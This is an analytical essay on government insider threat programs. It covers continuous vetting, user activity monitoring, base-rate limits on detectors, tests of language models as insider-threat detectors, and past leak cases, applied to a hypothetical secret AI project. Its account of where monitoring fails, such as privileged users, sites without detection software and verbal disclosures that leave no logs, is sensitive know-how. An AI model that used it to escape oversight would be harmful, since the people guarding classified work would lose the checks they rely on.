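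A clearance holder who objects to a secret AI project might show some sign of her views on social media. A federal directive already allows agencies to collect public posts for vetting, but most have avoided doing so, partly because they lack the staff and expertise, according to ClearanceJobs. AI could make up for that shortage. Even then, she couldn't discuss her objection in public without disclosing the project, and general worries about AI would do little to single her out because they are common among people who work on it.

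Unusual opinions are also not enough to disqualify someone from holding a clearance. ClearanceJobs describes a Defense Department contractor who received a clearance despite having shown an interest in the QAnon conspiracy theory and the Three Percenters, an armed militia movement. The case was one of two that year in which the department's hearings office considered the guideline on allegiance to the United States. A moral objection to one program is much weaker evidence of disloyalty than those interests.

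Supporters of continuous vetting often cite past leaks. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* illustrates the need for it with the cases of Chelsea Manning, the NSA contractors Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, and Reality Winner, who leaked an intelligence report in 2017. Periodic reinvestigation was too slow to stop them. But all four took classified material from work, which would not appear in a credit report or a court file. Their cases are a better argument for monitoring networks and workplaces than for checking records more often.

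### Removing, deterring and selecting people

Continuous vetting could reduce the number of potential leakers by removing people whom officials judge risky, deterring others, or filling secret projects with people unlikely to dissent.

The evidence is strongest for removal. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier than the old system for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones. The three-year figure is plausible because, with reinvestigations every six years, a problem that arises at a random time would go undetected for three years on average. The seven-year figure is more surprising because the average delay in a ten-year cycle would be five years, although late reinvestigations could explain the difference.

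In GAO's survey of 45 agencies, at least 31 volunteered that enrolling national security staff in continuous vetting or similar checks had brought benefits such as lower risk or lower costs. About half of the agencies said the wider reform had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new people, but only an estimated 22% of contractors reported an improvement, while 45% reported no change. These answers are opinions about vetting in general, and GAO did not ask whether the reform had prevented any leaks.

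Finding problems sooner would reduce leaks only if the people with problems were also the people likely to leak. The council publishes the number of alerts but not the number of clearances lost, so we can only estimate an upper limit on how many potential leakers vetting would remove. At the official rate, the imaginary project with 1,000 staff, including three potential leakers, would have about 45 new alerts a year. If alerts were unrelated to willingness to leak, each of the three would have at most a 4.5% chance of triggering one in a given year. Even if every alert ended in removal, the project would remove about one potential leaker every seven years.

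The link may be stronger than that, because some leakers act from resentment, and a person in serious personal trouble may have both debts and grievances. If potential leakers were three times as likely as their colleagues to set off an alert, the same project would remove one roughly every two and a half years. But most alerts don't end in removal, so the effect would be considerably smaller. It would be close to zero for people like the engineer, whose only motive is conscience.

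Deterrence has much less evidence behind it. People who know that the FBI will report an arrest may be less likely to drive drunk, or may tell their security officer about a debt before an alert reveals it. Record checks seem less likely to deter leaks, because talking to a journalist doesn't create the kind of record they search. Enrollment might still make some people more cautious by reminding them that the government is paying attention to them. None of the council's published measures tests this.

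How vetting affects who joins is also mostly guesswork. The council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because vetting is so slow and burdensome. This shows that vetting changes who takes these jobs, but it seems to favor patient applicants more than obedient ones. An AI engineer with several other offers might drop out for reasons unrelated to dissent. Managers could go further and choose only people with uneventful records and long, loyal service, which might well reduce the number who would ever consider leaking.

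However, a person's views can change even after long service. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Marine officer, supported the Vietnam War before he turned against it, partly because of reading the secret history he later leaked. Staff on a secret AI project would likewise learn the most troubling facts about it only after passing their vetting.

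## Monitoring what people do on classified networks

An engineer who decides the public should know about a secret AI project may have clean credit and criminal records. But if she starts collecting documents for a reporter, the computers she uses will probably record it. Agencies look for such signs through user activity monitoring.

The 2012 standards required agencies to have this capability but barely specified what it should include. The Committee on National Security Systems set out the details in Directive 504, issued on February 4, 2014, eight months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a technical bulletin, quotes the directive's definition of user activity monitoring as the "technical capability to observe and record the actions and activities of an individual". Agencies must be able to do this at any time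 and on any device that accesses government information, to detect insider threats and support investigations.

The requirement covers all classified systems, plus unclassified ones that hold information about weapons or military operations, according to the 2024 guide from the National Insider Threat Task Force. It extends to computers that aren't connected to any network.

### The five minimum capabilities

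The bulletin lists five things that an agency's monitoring must be able to do:

- record keystrokes, which show what a person typed
- capture the full content of applications, such as emails, chats and the data that a program imports or exports
- capture the screen, which shows what a person could read even if they typed nothing
- track a document after someone has changed its name or location, which the directive calls "file shadowing"
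- attribute all of these records to a specific user

The 2024 guide's list replaces attribution with the ability to set automatic alerts. An agency needs both in practice, because an alert is of little use if nobody knows whose activity caused it.

The guide warns agencies not to confuse user activity monitoring with the ordinary audit logs that classified networks also keep. An audit log might show that an analyst printed a 40-page file at 6 p.m. User activity monitoring could also show the pages themselves and an earlier message in which her manager asked for a paper copy, so it can clear people as well as incriminate them.

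Not all of the current rules are public. In September 2016 the committee added an annex on privileged users, such as system administrators, but the National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Technical* page lists the version with that annex as unavailable for public release. ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays*, a 2018 catalog of security controls, traces the concern about privileged users to a White House memorandum of February 2014. These users need special attention because many of them can change the systems that record what everyone else does.

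Monitoring also creates a new group of insiders. The ODNI catalog describes a central hub that collects records from across an agency, has stricter protection than the systems it monitors, and allows no wireless or remote access. The hub's analysts may see screen captures and messages from the most secret projects. If a state AI project had 50 staff, and ten analysts could read everything on the staff's screens, 60 people would have access to at least part of the secret.

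In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own insider threat division, and accused him of trying to pass secrets to a foreign government. Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), a commentary by Michael Crosland, uses the case to argue for stronger requirements. One proposal is to replace names with pseudonyms while analysts assess behavior, which would make it easier to monitor colleagues fairly. Crosland has a commercial interest in stronger requirements as a vice president at DTEX Systems, which sells monitoring software.

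### From records to a case

Nobody could watch every screen on a large network, so programs depend on the triggers that the 2012 policy describes. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as an alert whenever someone connects an unauthorized storage device.

Other triggers use anomaly scores, which measure how far a person's behavior departs from a baseline. Suppose an engineer normally opens about 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of ten. If she opens 90 one day, that is five standard deviations above her average. The software might combine this with the time of day, the folders she used and the habits of colleagues in similar jobs to produce a single score. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold will catch more leakers but also flag more innocent people.

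Directive 504 only recommends this kind of analysis. According to the bulletin, agencies "should" feed their monitoring data into a system that can identify anomalous behavior. Nextgov's commentary calls for a requirement and describes the technology as proven, but gives no figures for how many threats it catches or how often it is wrong. Crosland also says that agencies interpret file shadowing differently, so two agencies could claim to meet the directive while keeping different records.

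An analyst must review an alarm before it becomes a case. The National Insider Threat Task Force regards monitoring as the work of analysts, who use software as a tool. An analyst might first check the personnel file and find that the engineer changed teams on Monday, which would explain Tuesday's 90 files. If analysts find no such explanation, at some agencies they can replay her activity or watch it in near real time before deciding whether to refer the case.

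The guide also advises agencies to have lawyers review their triggers and to use statistics to drop those that produce little of value. This could be difficult in an AI project, where engineers may routinely move very large files, run experiments overnight and switch tasks every few weeks. All of these would look suspicious in a payroll office. As AI agents take over routine work, the remaining employees' habits will also change, making their old baselines less informative.

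### Stopping, tracing and deterring

An agency can use the same records to stop a leak, to trace one afterwards or to deter people from leaking at all.

Monitoring software mostly records what happens, so to stop a leak, someone has to act on the alarm, or another tool has to block the transfer, before the material gets out. Homeland Security needed 13 days for an average vetting alert, which may be acceptable for an unpaid debt but would be much too slow when someone is sending a document to a newspaper. Acting quickly also means acting on weak evidence, so some innocent people will lose access to their work while analysts investigate.

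Tracing a leak can take months and still succeed. Investigators know which document appeared in the press, so they can search for everyone who opened, copied or printed it. They need complete records and reliable attribution more than a clever detector. Their main difficulty is that many people may have handled the document for good reasons.

Deterrence depends on what employees believe about monitoring. The best evidence comes from research on polygraphs, another screening tool. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, concluded that polygraph screening probably deters some security violations and prompts some confessions. These effects depend on people believing the test works, whether or not it does. The council relied on field reports and indirect evidence because nobody had measured the effect directly.

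The council also considered "friendly" thresholds, at which a polygraph test flags very few people and misses most spies. Such a test might still deter some people, especially if they don't know the threshold, but less so if everyone learned that nobody fails. User activity monitoring may deter leaks better than a polygraph because it also leaves evidence for investigators to search later. But it has less effect on people who are willing to go to prison for what they disclose.

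The council also warned that officials who overestimate the polygraph may relax other safeguards. The managers of a secret project could make the same mistake if they took a lack of alerts from their monitoring system as proof that they had no potential leakers.

### Why most alarms are false

Leakers are so rare that even a good detector will mostly flag innocent people. Nobody knows the true number, but suppose that 40 out of 4 million people, or one in 100,000, will leak this year. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else over the year.

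The detector will raise 36 true alarms and about 40,000 false ones. Only about 0.09% of alarms, or one in 1,100, will point to a leaker. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of leakers the detector catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

An alarm still multiplies the odds that a person is a leaker by 90, but those odds were tiny to begin with. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one innocent person in 111,000, instead of one in 100.

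The government could afford an initial review of every alarm. At four hours each, reviewing 40,000 alarms would take about 80 full-time analysts. Fully investigating every alarm, at two working weeks each, would take about 1,600. Keeping analysts alert may be harder than paying them. An analyst who reviewed 500 alarms a year would see one caused by a real leaker about once every two years, and might well dismiss it along with the others.

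The National Research Council made a similar calculation for an imaginary group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. It assumed the test was more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be in practice. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to produce few false alarms, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

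The National Research Council used a base rate of one in 1,000, which is 100 times the rate assumed here for leakers. It found that the base rate affects the ratio of false to true alarms far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold does. It also noted that any test of similar accuracy would have the same problem, so the argument applies to monitoring software as well.

The base rate of leaks could be higher than one in 100,000. The council thought unauthorized disclosure was probably far more common than espionage, partly because it includes secrets that people tell their partners. But even with 400 leakers among the 4 million people, less than 1% of the alarms would point to an actual leaker.

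### Smaller groups and known leaks

In a secret project of 500 people, the same detector would raise about five false alarms a year. If these people are no more likely to leak than other clearance holders, each alarm is no more likely to be right. But the project could investigate every alarm thoroughly, which is hardly possible with 40,000. The detector would have a 90% chance of flagging a leaker, and there would be a good chance that someone would take the alarm seriously.

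Managers of a small project could also tolerate a lower threshold. Suppose that at this threshold the detector caught 99% of leakers but wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else. A project of 500 would then have about 50 false alarms a year, or one a week, while the government as a whole would have 400,000. If AI reduced the project's staff to 50, there would be about five a year. Automation could therefore make monitoring more effective as well as reducing the number of people to monitor.

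Alarms are also more likely to be right once investigators know a leak has happened. The table shows the original detector, which has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, applied to different groups.

| Group | People | Leakers | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearance holders, over a year | 4,000,000 | 40 | 36 | about 40,000 | 0.09% |
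| A secret project at the same base rate, over a year | 500 | 0.005 | 0.0045 | about 5 | 0.09% |
| The same project when one member has leaked | 500 | 1 | 0.9 | about 5 | 15% |
| People who opened the leaked document | 50 | 1 | 0.9 | about 0.5 | 65% |

The fractions are averages. At the general base rate, for example, the project would have a leaker only once in 200 years.

The National Research Council found a similar contrast for the polygraph. It considered a moderately accurate test that catches half of the people who are lying. If criminal suspects each had a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who failed the test would be guilty. If one in 1,000 employees were guilty, 0.4% of those who failed would be guilty.

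The last row of the table is optimistic because it assumes that the leaker is among the 50 people and that the detector is as accurate for them as for other employees. If the leaker learned the secret some other way, all the suspicion would fall on innocent people. People who work with a project's most sensitive documents may also have unusual habits for innocent reasons, which could make the detector less accurate. Still, the calculation suggests that monitoring is much better at finding the source of a known leak than at identifying a future leaker from the whole workforce.

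False alarms do harm in small projects too. The council warned that they can damage morale, reduce productivity and drive away essential staff, and that they do more harm when the innocent people are important to national security. Five engineers under investigation each year might be tolerable in a project of 500. But once AI has replaced most of the staff, each remaining person may be very hard to do without, and managers may hesitate to suspend someone over a weak alarm. The council advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and it would be sensible to treat monitoring alarms the same way.

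### Language models as detectors

Language models might produce better alarms because they can read emails and chats and compare events across several kinds of records. A fixed rule can only detect that someone sent 30 files, but a model might also take into account the message in which a colleague asked for them. Researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026, with very mixed results.

*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best detection figures. Its system combines votes from several models and repeatedly rewrites its own instructions to improve its performance. In tests on two versions of the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University produced by simulating a company's employees, the system detected about 99% of malicious activity in both and wrongly flagged about 2% of normal activity.

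The results depended heavily on the choice of model. With the same instructions, Llama 3.3 wrongly flagged more than 60% of normal activity in both versions of the dataset. The test was also easier than real monitoring in at least two ways. The researchers kept fewer than 20,000 normal samples, although one of the full versions has about 80 million log entries. They also refined the system's instructions on samples from the older version, so its results on that version may be too favorable.

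In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Gelman, Hastings and Kenley tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on 385 artificial log messages, only four of which showed an insider threat. Both models found all four in each of three runs. But Claude wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless messages and GPT-4o about 44%, so only about 9% of Claude's alarms and 2% of GPT-4o's were right.

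Claude classified 90% of the messages correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 99%, because only 1% of the messages were threats. Even that share is 1,000 times the base rate assumed above for leakers. Claude may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to generate the messages.

These error rates apply to individual messages or samples of activity, while the 1% in the base-rate calculation applies to a person over a whole year. If a detector checked each of 500 people once every working day and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time, it would raise about 1,250 false alarms a year instead of five. To keep to five false alarms, it could wrongly flag someone only about once in 25,000 daily checks. None of these studies came close to showing that a language model can be that accurate.

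The way researchers select test data can also change the result completely. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) used the newer of Li and colleagues' two CERT versions. One model rated short stretches of a user's activity on 17 signs of risk, such as unusual working hours or access to sensitive files. A second model then processed the ratings in sequence and classified each stretch as malicious or not.

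Their best system found 94% of the malicious stretches, and 49% of its alarms were right, an improvement on an earlier language model system. But about 46% of the test data was malicious, so flagging stretches at random would have been right almost as often. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 86% of the harmless stretches, compared with about 2% of normal samples for RedChronos on data from the same simulated company.

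All the harmless stretches of activity in the test also came from the 99 simulated employees who did something malicious at some point, because the test excluded the 1,901 innocent employees. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the system would be right less often on ordinary, mostly harmless activity, and they don't claim a false alarm rate for real use.

A detector can also notice a real attack but blame the wrong person. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. In the main test, all ten identified the two employees they were meant to find, one disgruntled and one malicious, but eight also accused a colleague whose account the malicious employee had taken over. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared the colleague by working out that the suspicious session didn't match the devices he normally used.

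The directive requires activity to be attributed to a specific user, but computer records identify only an account, and investigators still have to establish who was using it. In a small secret project, blaming the wrong person could remove an essential engineer and leave the real culprit in place.

Before anything had gone wrong, most models in Flynt's study flagged one of 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 flagged 39. No model identified either culprit before their behavior changed, which is reassuring for employees who merely hold unpopular opinions but means the models gave no early warning.

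Flynt used only one simulated company and one way of organizing the investigation. The data also contained deliberate clues that real records would rarely include, such as a field that linked the final step of a theft to its first day.

The main weakness of this research is its reliance on synthetic data. Real records are private and confirmed cases are scarce, so researchers use simulated threats invented by other researchers or by models. A simulated thief who copies files at midnight may have little in common with an engineer who spends a year deciding whether to contact a journalist. The polygraph research had a similar problem. Most of the 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy involved mock crimes, and the council thought the studies almost certainly overstated the test's accuracy.

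More capable models have appeared since these studies and would probably make fewer mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 cleared the innocent colleague while two smaller Claude models did not, which suggests capability helps. But a model would have to raise far fewer false alarms to overcome the low base rate of insider threats among millions of people.

AI might make a bigger difference by investigating alarms than by raising them. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors can make good use of an imperfect screening test if they have a more accurate test for the patients it flags. It said the polygraph had no such follow-up test. Investigators can follow up a monitoring alarm by closely reading everything the person did that month. Paying human analysts to do this is expensive, but using AI could become cheap, so the government might be able to examine all 40,000 alarms almost as carefully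 as a small project examines five.

Some evidence from real use suggests that AI can save analysts' time. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, uses RedChronos in its security center. Li and colleagues estimate that it reduces the number of logs people there have to review by about 90%, but they don't report how many real threats it found or how many were in the logs nobody reviewed.

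## What leaks since 2012 show about the programs

Premise 2 of the argument is that insider threat programs make people less willing to leak, or stop them in time. The public record is a biased test of this because a leak that reaches the press can become famous, while one that a program prevented may leave only a classified personnel file, or no record at all if the person decided against leaking. We can't use the known cases to estimate how often the programs succeed, but they are more useful for seeing how the programs fail, because investigators have usually reconstructed what the agency's systems recorded and who could have acted on it.

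### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contractor who worked on computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. He flew to Hong Kong on May 20, 2013, just as the 180-day period for agencies to set up insider threat programs was ending.

The NSA sent two criminal referrals to the Justice Department on June 6, the day *The Guardian* published its first story based on Snowden's documents, according to *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Snowden, who now lives in Russia, named himself as the source three days later. By then he had given journalists a huge collection of files and was beyond the reach of US law enforcement.

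The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Edward Snowden had begun copying files in bulk in the summer of 2012 and had removed about 1.5 million documents. Snowden disputes much of the committee's account. If its dates are right, he copied secrets for most of a year and nobody stopped him.

One reason the NSA did not stop Edward Snowden is that it had not finished installing its defenses. Officials told Reuters in October 2013 that the Hawaii site where he worked had not received the agency's latest software for detecting insider threats because it lacked the bandwidth to run it. Snowden was also a privileged user, with wide access to the systems he maintained.

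His case is weak evidence about today's programs, since Directive 504 and most of the monitoring it requires came afterwards. But it shows how much damage a gap at one site can do. Identifying the leaker does nothing to limit the leak once they have copied the files and left the country.

### Reality Winner

Four years later, the NSA's records worked much better. Reality Winner, a former Air Force linguist, worked for an NSA contractor in Georgia. On May 9, 2017, she printed one top secret report about Russian cyberattacks on the US election system and then mailed it to The Intercept, a news site.

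The Intercept contacted the NSA about the document on May 30, and the agency told the FBI on June 1. According to the FBI's affidavit, an internal audit found that six people had printed the report. Of the six, only Winner had exchanged emails with the news site from her work computer. Agents arrested her on June 3, and The Intercept published its story two days later. She pleaded guilty and received a 63-month sentence, which prosecutors described as the longest a federal court had imposed for a leak to the media.

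The NSA identified Winner within days but did not stop the leak. The search went much as the base-rate calculation for a known leak would predict. The audit narrowed the NSA's huge workforce to six suspects, and a second record pointed to one of them. Before May 30, though, investigators had no leaked document to search for. It is hardly unusual for someone with a top secret clearance to print one report, and the affidavit mentions no earlier alarm.

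The FBI was also fairly quick to find Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who had worked at the agency since 2016. Top secret information he had passed on appeared on social media in October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*. Agents arrested him the next month.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job gave him access to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a top secret network used across the government. The FBI believes he was posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). He posted text at first, then around January 2023 started posting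 photographs of documents, some of which gave troop locations in a current war.

The FBI arrested Jack Teixeira on April 13, 2023, about 14 months after he first posted classified information and a week after the leak made the news. He later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

Members of his unit had noticed odd behavior long before that. The inspector general describes four incidents:

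- **July or August 2022.** Someone saw him reading intelligence on top secret websites. His supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down.
- **September 15, 2022.** A colleague saw him reading intelligence again and making notes. The unit told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had destroyed it.
- **October 25, 2022.** At a briefing he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others, apparently using secrets he had no need to know. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
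- **January 30, 2023.** A colleague saw him viewing intelligence yet again.

Supervisors wrote memos about the last three incidents but did not give them to security officials. After the fourth incident, those officials received only a "substantially minimized" account and took no further action. The inspector general found that three people had understood their duty to report and intentionally failed to do so. Some members of the unit feared that security officials would "overreact".

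CBS News reported that the Air Force's watchdog found Jack Teixeira's unit had failed to act, and that the Air Force took action against 15 people. His supervisors did not know he was posting secrets, so the stakes may have seemed much lower to them than they were.

The 2012 standards rely on co-workers to report what software can't detect, and in this case they saw a lot. The inspector general thought a full report from any of the three could have shortened the leak by several months. Even an immediate report of the first incident, though, would have come about five months after the first posts.

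The technical controls were also weak. Nothing monitored print jobs, and people on the night shift could be alone for hours. According to the FBI's affidavit, logs did record Teixeira opening one secret document about a day before it appeared online, and searching classified reports for the word "leak" on the day the story broke. As with Manning, these records mainly helped investigators after the fact. The Air Force's insider threat hub never got the early warnings the unit should have sent.

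Teixeira's background check had also turned up negative information, though not enough to deny him a clearance in June 2021. The inspector general saw signs that he could have been a candidate for enhanced monitoring. But investigators don't routinely share such findings with a person's unit, so his supervisors judged each incident without knowing what the check had found.

The unit even encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings, under an effort called "know your why", so that they would appreciate the importance of their work. The inspector general called this improper because technicians need access to the system but not to the intelligence on it. Many people in the unit also assumed that anyone with the right clearance could read whatever they found there. A secret AI project could avoid both mistakes fairly easily, but its managers would have to give up an obvious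 way of motivating staff.

### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, according to court documents cited in the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. He had joined the agency in 2019 and held a top secret clearance.

In March 2025, Laatsch sent an email that criticized the Trump administration and offered secrets to a friendly foreign government. ClearanceJobs cites a *Washington Post* report that the country was Germany. The FBI received a tip that month and set up an operation to intercept the material. Agents arrested him on May 29, after he left classified information at an agreed place. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*.

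Laatsch's case was attempted espionage, so it shows little about how well programs stop leaks. The FBI learned of his offer from a tip, and a journalist who received the same offer would be very unlikely to report it. Journalists can expose a source by accident, as The Intercept did when it tried to verify Winner's document, but only after they already have the secret.

The evidence about the staff of these programs does apply to leaks. Laatsch's stated motive was political disagreement, which is also a common motive for leaking, and his work on insider threats did not deter him. If he had written to a newspaper, the division would have had to detect him itself. The public account of the case credits the tip and mentions no alarm from the division's own monitoring.

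### The Pentagon's search for leakers in 2026

In August 2026, several news stories described how far the war with Iran had run down US stocks of munitions, including long-range missiles and Patriot interceptors. Investigators then gave polygraph tests to about 50 military officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which helps the country's top military officers with planning and advice. The investigators asked them whether they had disclosed classified information to the press, The Jerusalem Post reported, citing *The New York Times*.

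CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reported that investigators tested some of the highest-ranking officials in the military. The New Region reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was not tested. The Joint Staff employs between 1,500 and 2,000 people, so investigators tested only about 3% of them, presumably those they thought most likely to have seen the figures.

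Two sources told CBS News that nobody had failed, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Dozens of Joint Staff Members Given Polygraphs in Hunt for Leakers* (2026). This is weak evidence that all 50 were innocent. If the test wrongly failed one innocent person in ten, 50 innocent people would all pass only about 0.5% of the time, so the examiners probably used a lenient threshold, like the one that let eight of ten spies pass in the National Research Council's example. If investigators began with a 50% belief that the leaker was among the 50, everyone passing such a test should have reduced that belief only to about 44%.

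The wider search for leakers produced a result two months later, in late October, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, who led strategy and planning for the Joint Staff. A senior Pentagon official accused Sylvia of failing three polygraphs about leaking, according to *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026). A different official said that Sylvia had failed four and had acknowledged misconduct, according to *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026).

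An internal Pentagon report alleges that Sylvia first gave a *Wall Street Journal* reporter information about Ukraine and Iran in the fall of 2025, and spoke once to a *New York Times* reporter about the removal of military leaders. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon fires top general for alleged leaks to the media* describes the allegations and says the Pentagon has referred the case to the Justice Department. The tracker lists no Espionage Act charge against him.

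None of these accounts ties Sylvia to the stockpile stories, so the source of those stories may still be unknown. His failed tests also seem to conflict with the September reports that nobody had failed, but he may have taken the tests later, or the sources for those reports may have been wrong.

If the allegations are true, investigators took about a year to identify Sylvia, compared with days for Winner, possibly because Winner mailed a document while Sylvia reportedly talked to reporters. A conversation outside the office leaves nothing in a print log, and a senior planner has good reason to know many secrets. Investigators in such cases depend much more on confessions. The tests may have helped them get one here, but they can't count on tests to do so. In January 1982, 25 people at the Pentagon took lie detector tests after the press reported on a closed meeting about the defense budget.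 *25 Take Lie Tests as Pentagon Seeks Disclosure Source*, a newspaper report from the time, says officials had little hope of finding the source.

### Referrals and prosecutions

When agencies think a leak may be a crime, they send the Justice Department a referral, or "crimes report". The table's figures for 2009 to 2018 come from the Federation of American Scientists, including *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017) for 2016 and a 2019 publication for 2017 and 2018. The figures for 2019 come from POGO, and those for 2020 come from a Justice Department letter.

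| Year | Leak referrals |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 44 |
| 2010 | 33 |
| 2011 | 41 |
| 2012 | 46 |
| 2013 | 55 |
| 2014 | 41 |
| 2015 | 18 |
| 2016 | 37 |
| 2017 | 120 |
| 2018 | 88 |
| 2019 | 71 |
| 2020 | 55 |

The 2020 figure may be too low, because POGO counted 55 referrals in the first three quarters of that year. No later annual count seems to be public. Kevin Gosztola, a journalist who opposes leak prosecutions, says the number of referrals under the current administration is unknown (2026, *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves*).

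Prosecutions are far rarer than referrals, although no comparable annual series exists for them. The Obama administration brought at least eight leak cases, more than all previous administrations combined, according to The Washington Times (2017). Agencies made 315 referrals in those eight years, or about 40 for every prosecution. For the first Trump administration, POGO linked referrals to the prosecutions of Winner, Terry Albury, Daniel Hale and Henry Kyle Frese. Gosztola names three people whom the Justice Department has charged under the Espionage Act since 2025 over alleged leaks to the press. The FBI arrested a government contractor on October 23, 2026, over secrets that ended up in an online publication, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026).

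The Justice Department explained the low numbers to Congress in 2010. Most referrals lacked enough information to open an investigation, usually because the agency had not identified everyone with authorized access to the secret. The FBI found suspects in about half of the cases it investigated between 2005 and 2009, and even then prosecution was "extremely rare". A trial can also confirm that a story was true and reveal more secrets.

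A secret AI project would remove the most common obstacle to identifying leakers, because everyone with access to a compartment is on a list and investigators could start with that list on the first day. A leaker's chance of being identified could therefore be much higher than in most past leaks, as long as the secret had not spread to people outside the list.

### Why the counts don't measure deterrence

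The referral counts don't show that leaks fell after the 2012 policy. Agencies averaged 41 referrals a year from 2009 to 2012, 38 from 2013 to 2016 and about 84 from 2017 to 2020. The District Sentinel reported that Steven Aftergood, the Federation's secrecy specialist, interpreted the 2016 figure as "a baseline of leakiness" that persisted despite official efforts.

However, the number of referrals depends on at least three things that nobody has measured:

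referrals = *w* × (1 − *d*) × *r*

Here *w* is the number of leaks that would happen without any program, *d* is the share that programs prevent, and *r* is the share of the remaining leaks that agencies refer to the Justice Department. Suppose there would be 400 leaks a year without a program. If the program prevents none and agencies refer 10% of leaks, the department gets 40 referrals. If the program prevents three quarters of them and agencies refer 40% of the rest, the department still gets 40.

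The share of leaks that agencies refer to the Justice Department changes over time. In the ten years before 2017, the CIA made 93% of its referrals in the same year that it opened a file on the leak. In 2017 it made 75 referrals, only 41% of them from files opened that year, according to POGO. So about 44 of that year's referrals concerned older files, mostly from the Obama years. Without them, the 2017 total for all agencies would have been about 76, still twice the 2016 figure. The rest of the rise could reflect more leaks or a greater readiness to report them. David Laufman, who supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department until early 2018, remembered a surge in referrals, with more cases too weak to investigate.

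Aftergood has offered both explanations. In Euronews (2019), he took the rise as a probable sign of more leaking, but he later told POGO that complaints from the president may have led agencies to refer leaks they would once have ignored or handled internally. Referrals can also fall for reasons other than a drop in leaking. In July 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder said the Justice Department would look at ways for agencies to deal with leaks themselves, for example by withdrawing clearances. Referrals fell over the next two years, perhaps partly for that reason.

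The counts also don't reflect the size of a leak. The years of the Manning and Snowden disclosures look fairly ordinary, although each disclosure released more secrets than hundreds of typical leaks combined.

Prosecutors hope to "deter" further leaks, as the Justice Department stressed in the Frese case, according to The Intercept (2021). Some of the best evidence that deterrence works comes from journalists. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed 46 journalists for *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), and many said that officials had become more reluctant to talk, even about unclassified matters. The journalists attributed this to leak prosecutions and insider threat programs as well as mass surveillance.

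These interviews are good evidence that some sources stopped talking. But the two organizations opposed the surveillance they were studying, and neither they nor the journalists could count the people who never made contact. The sources who stopped talking may also have been cautious people who would have revealed little anyway. Well-publicized prosecutions did not deter everyone, since Winner, Teixeira and Rahman all leaked after them.

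### Why officials tolerate leaks

In "The Leaky Leviathan" (2013), the Columbia law professor David Pozen asked why the government condemns leaks fiercely but punishes few of them. He argued that the executive branch tolerates leaks because they serve its interests, and that the usual explanation, the difficulty of catching leakers, is only part of the reason.

Officials often want to release information without announcing it, whether to test a policy idea, put pressure on a foreign government or answer a critic. Pozen calls such an authorized disclosure a "plant", and uses "pleak" for the many disclosures that fall between a plant and a leak. A plant works best if readers can't be sure that it is one. If the government punished every real leak, reporters and foreign governments would recognize any unpunished disclosure as a plant and trust it less. Tolerating some real leaks also keeps Congress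 and the press partly informed, which reduces pressure for stricter limits on secrecy.

This tolerance mostly benefits senior officials. They know reporters, they often have authority to speak for the government, and even their colleagues may not know whether a disclosure was approved. The Justice Department also consults the agency that referred a case before deciding whether to investigate, which Pozen says can give the agency's leaders "an effective veto". A junior analyst who sends a document to a reporter has none of these protections.

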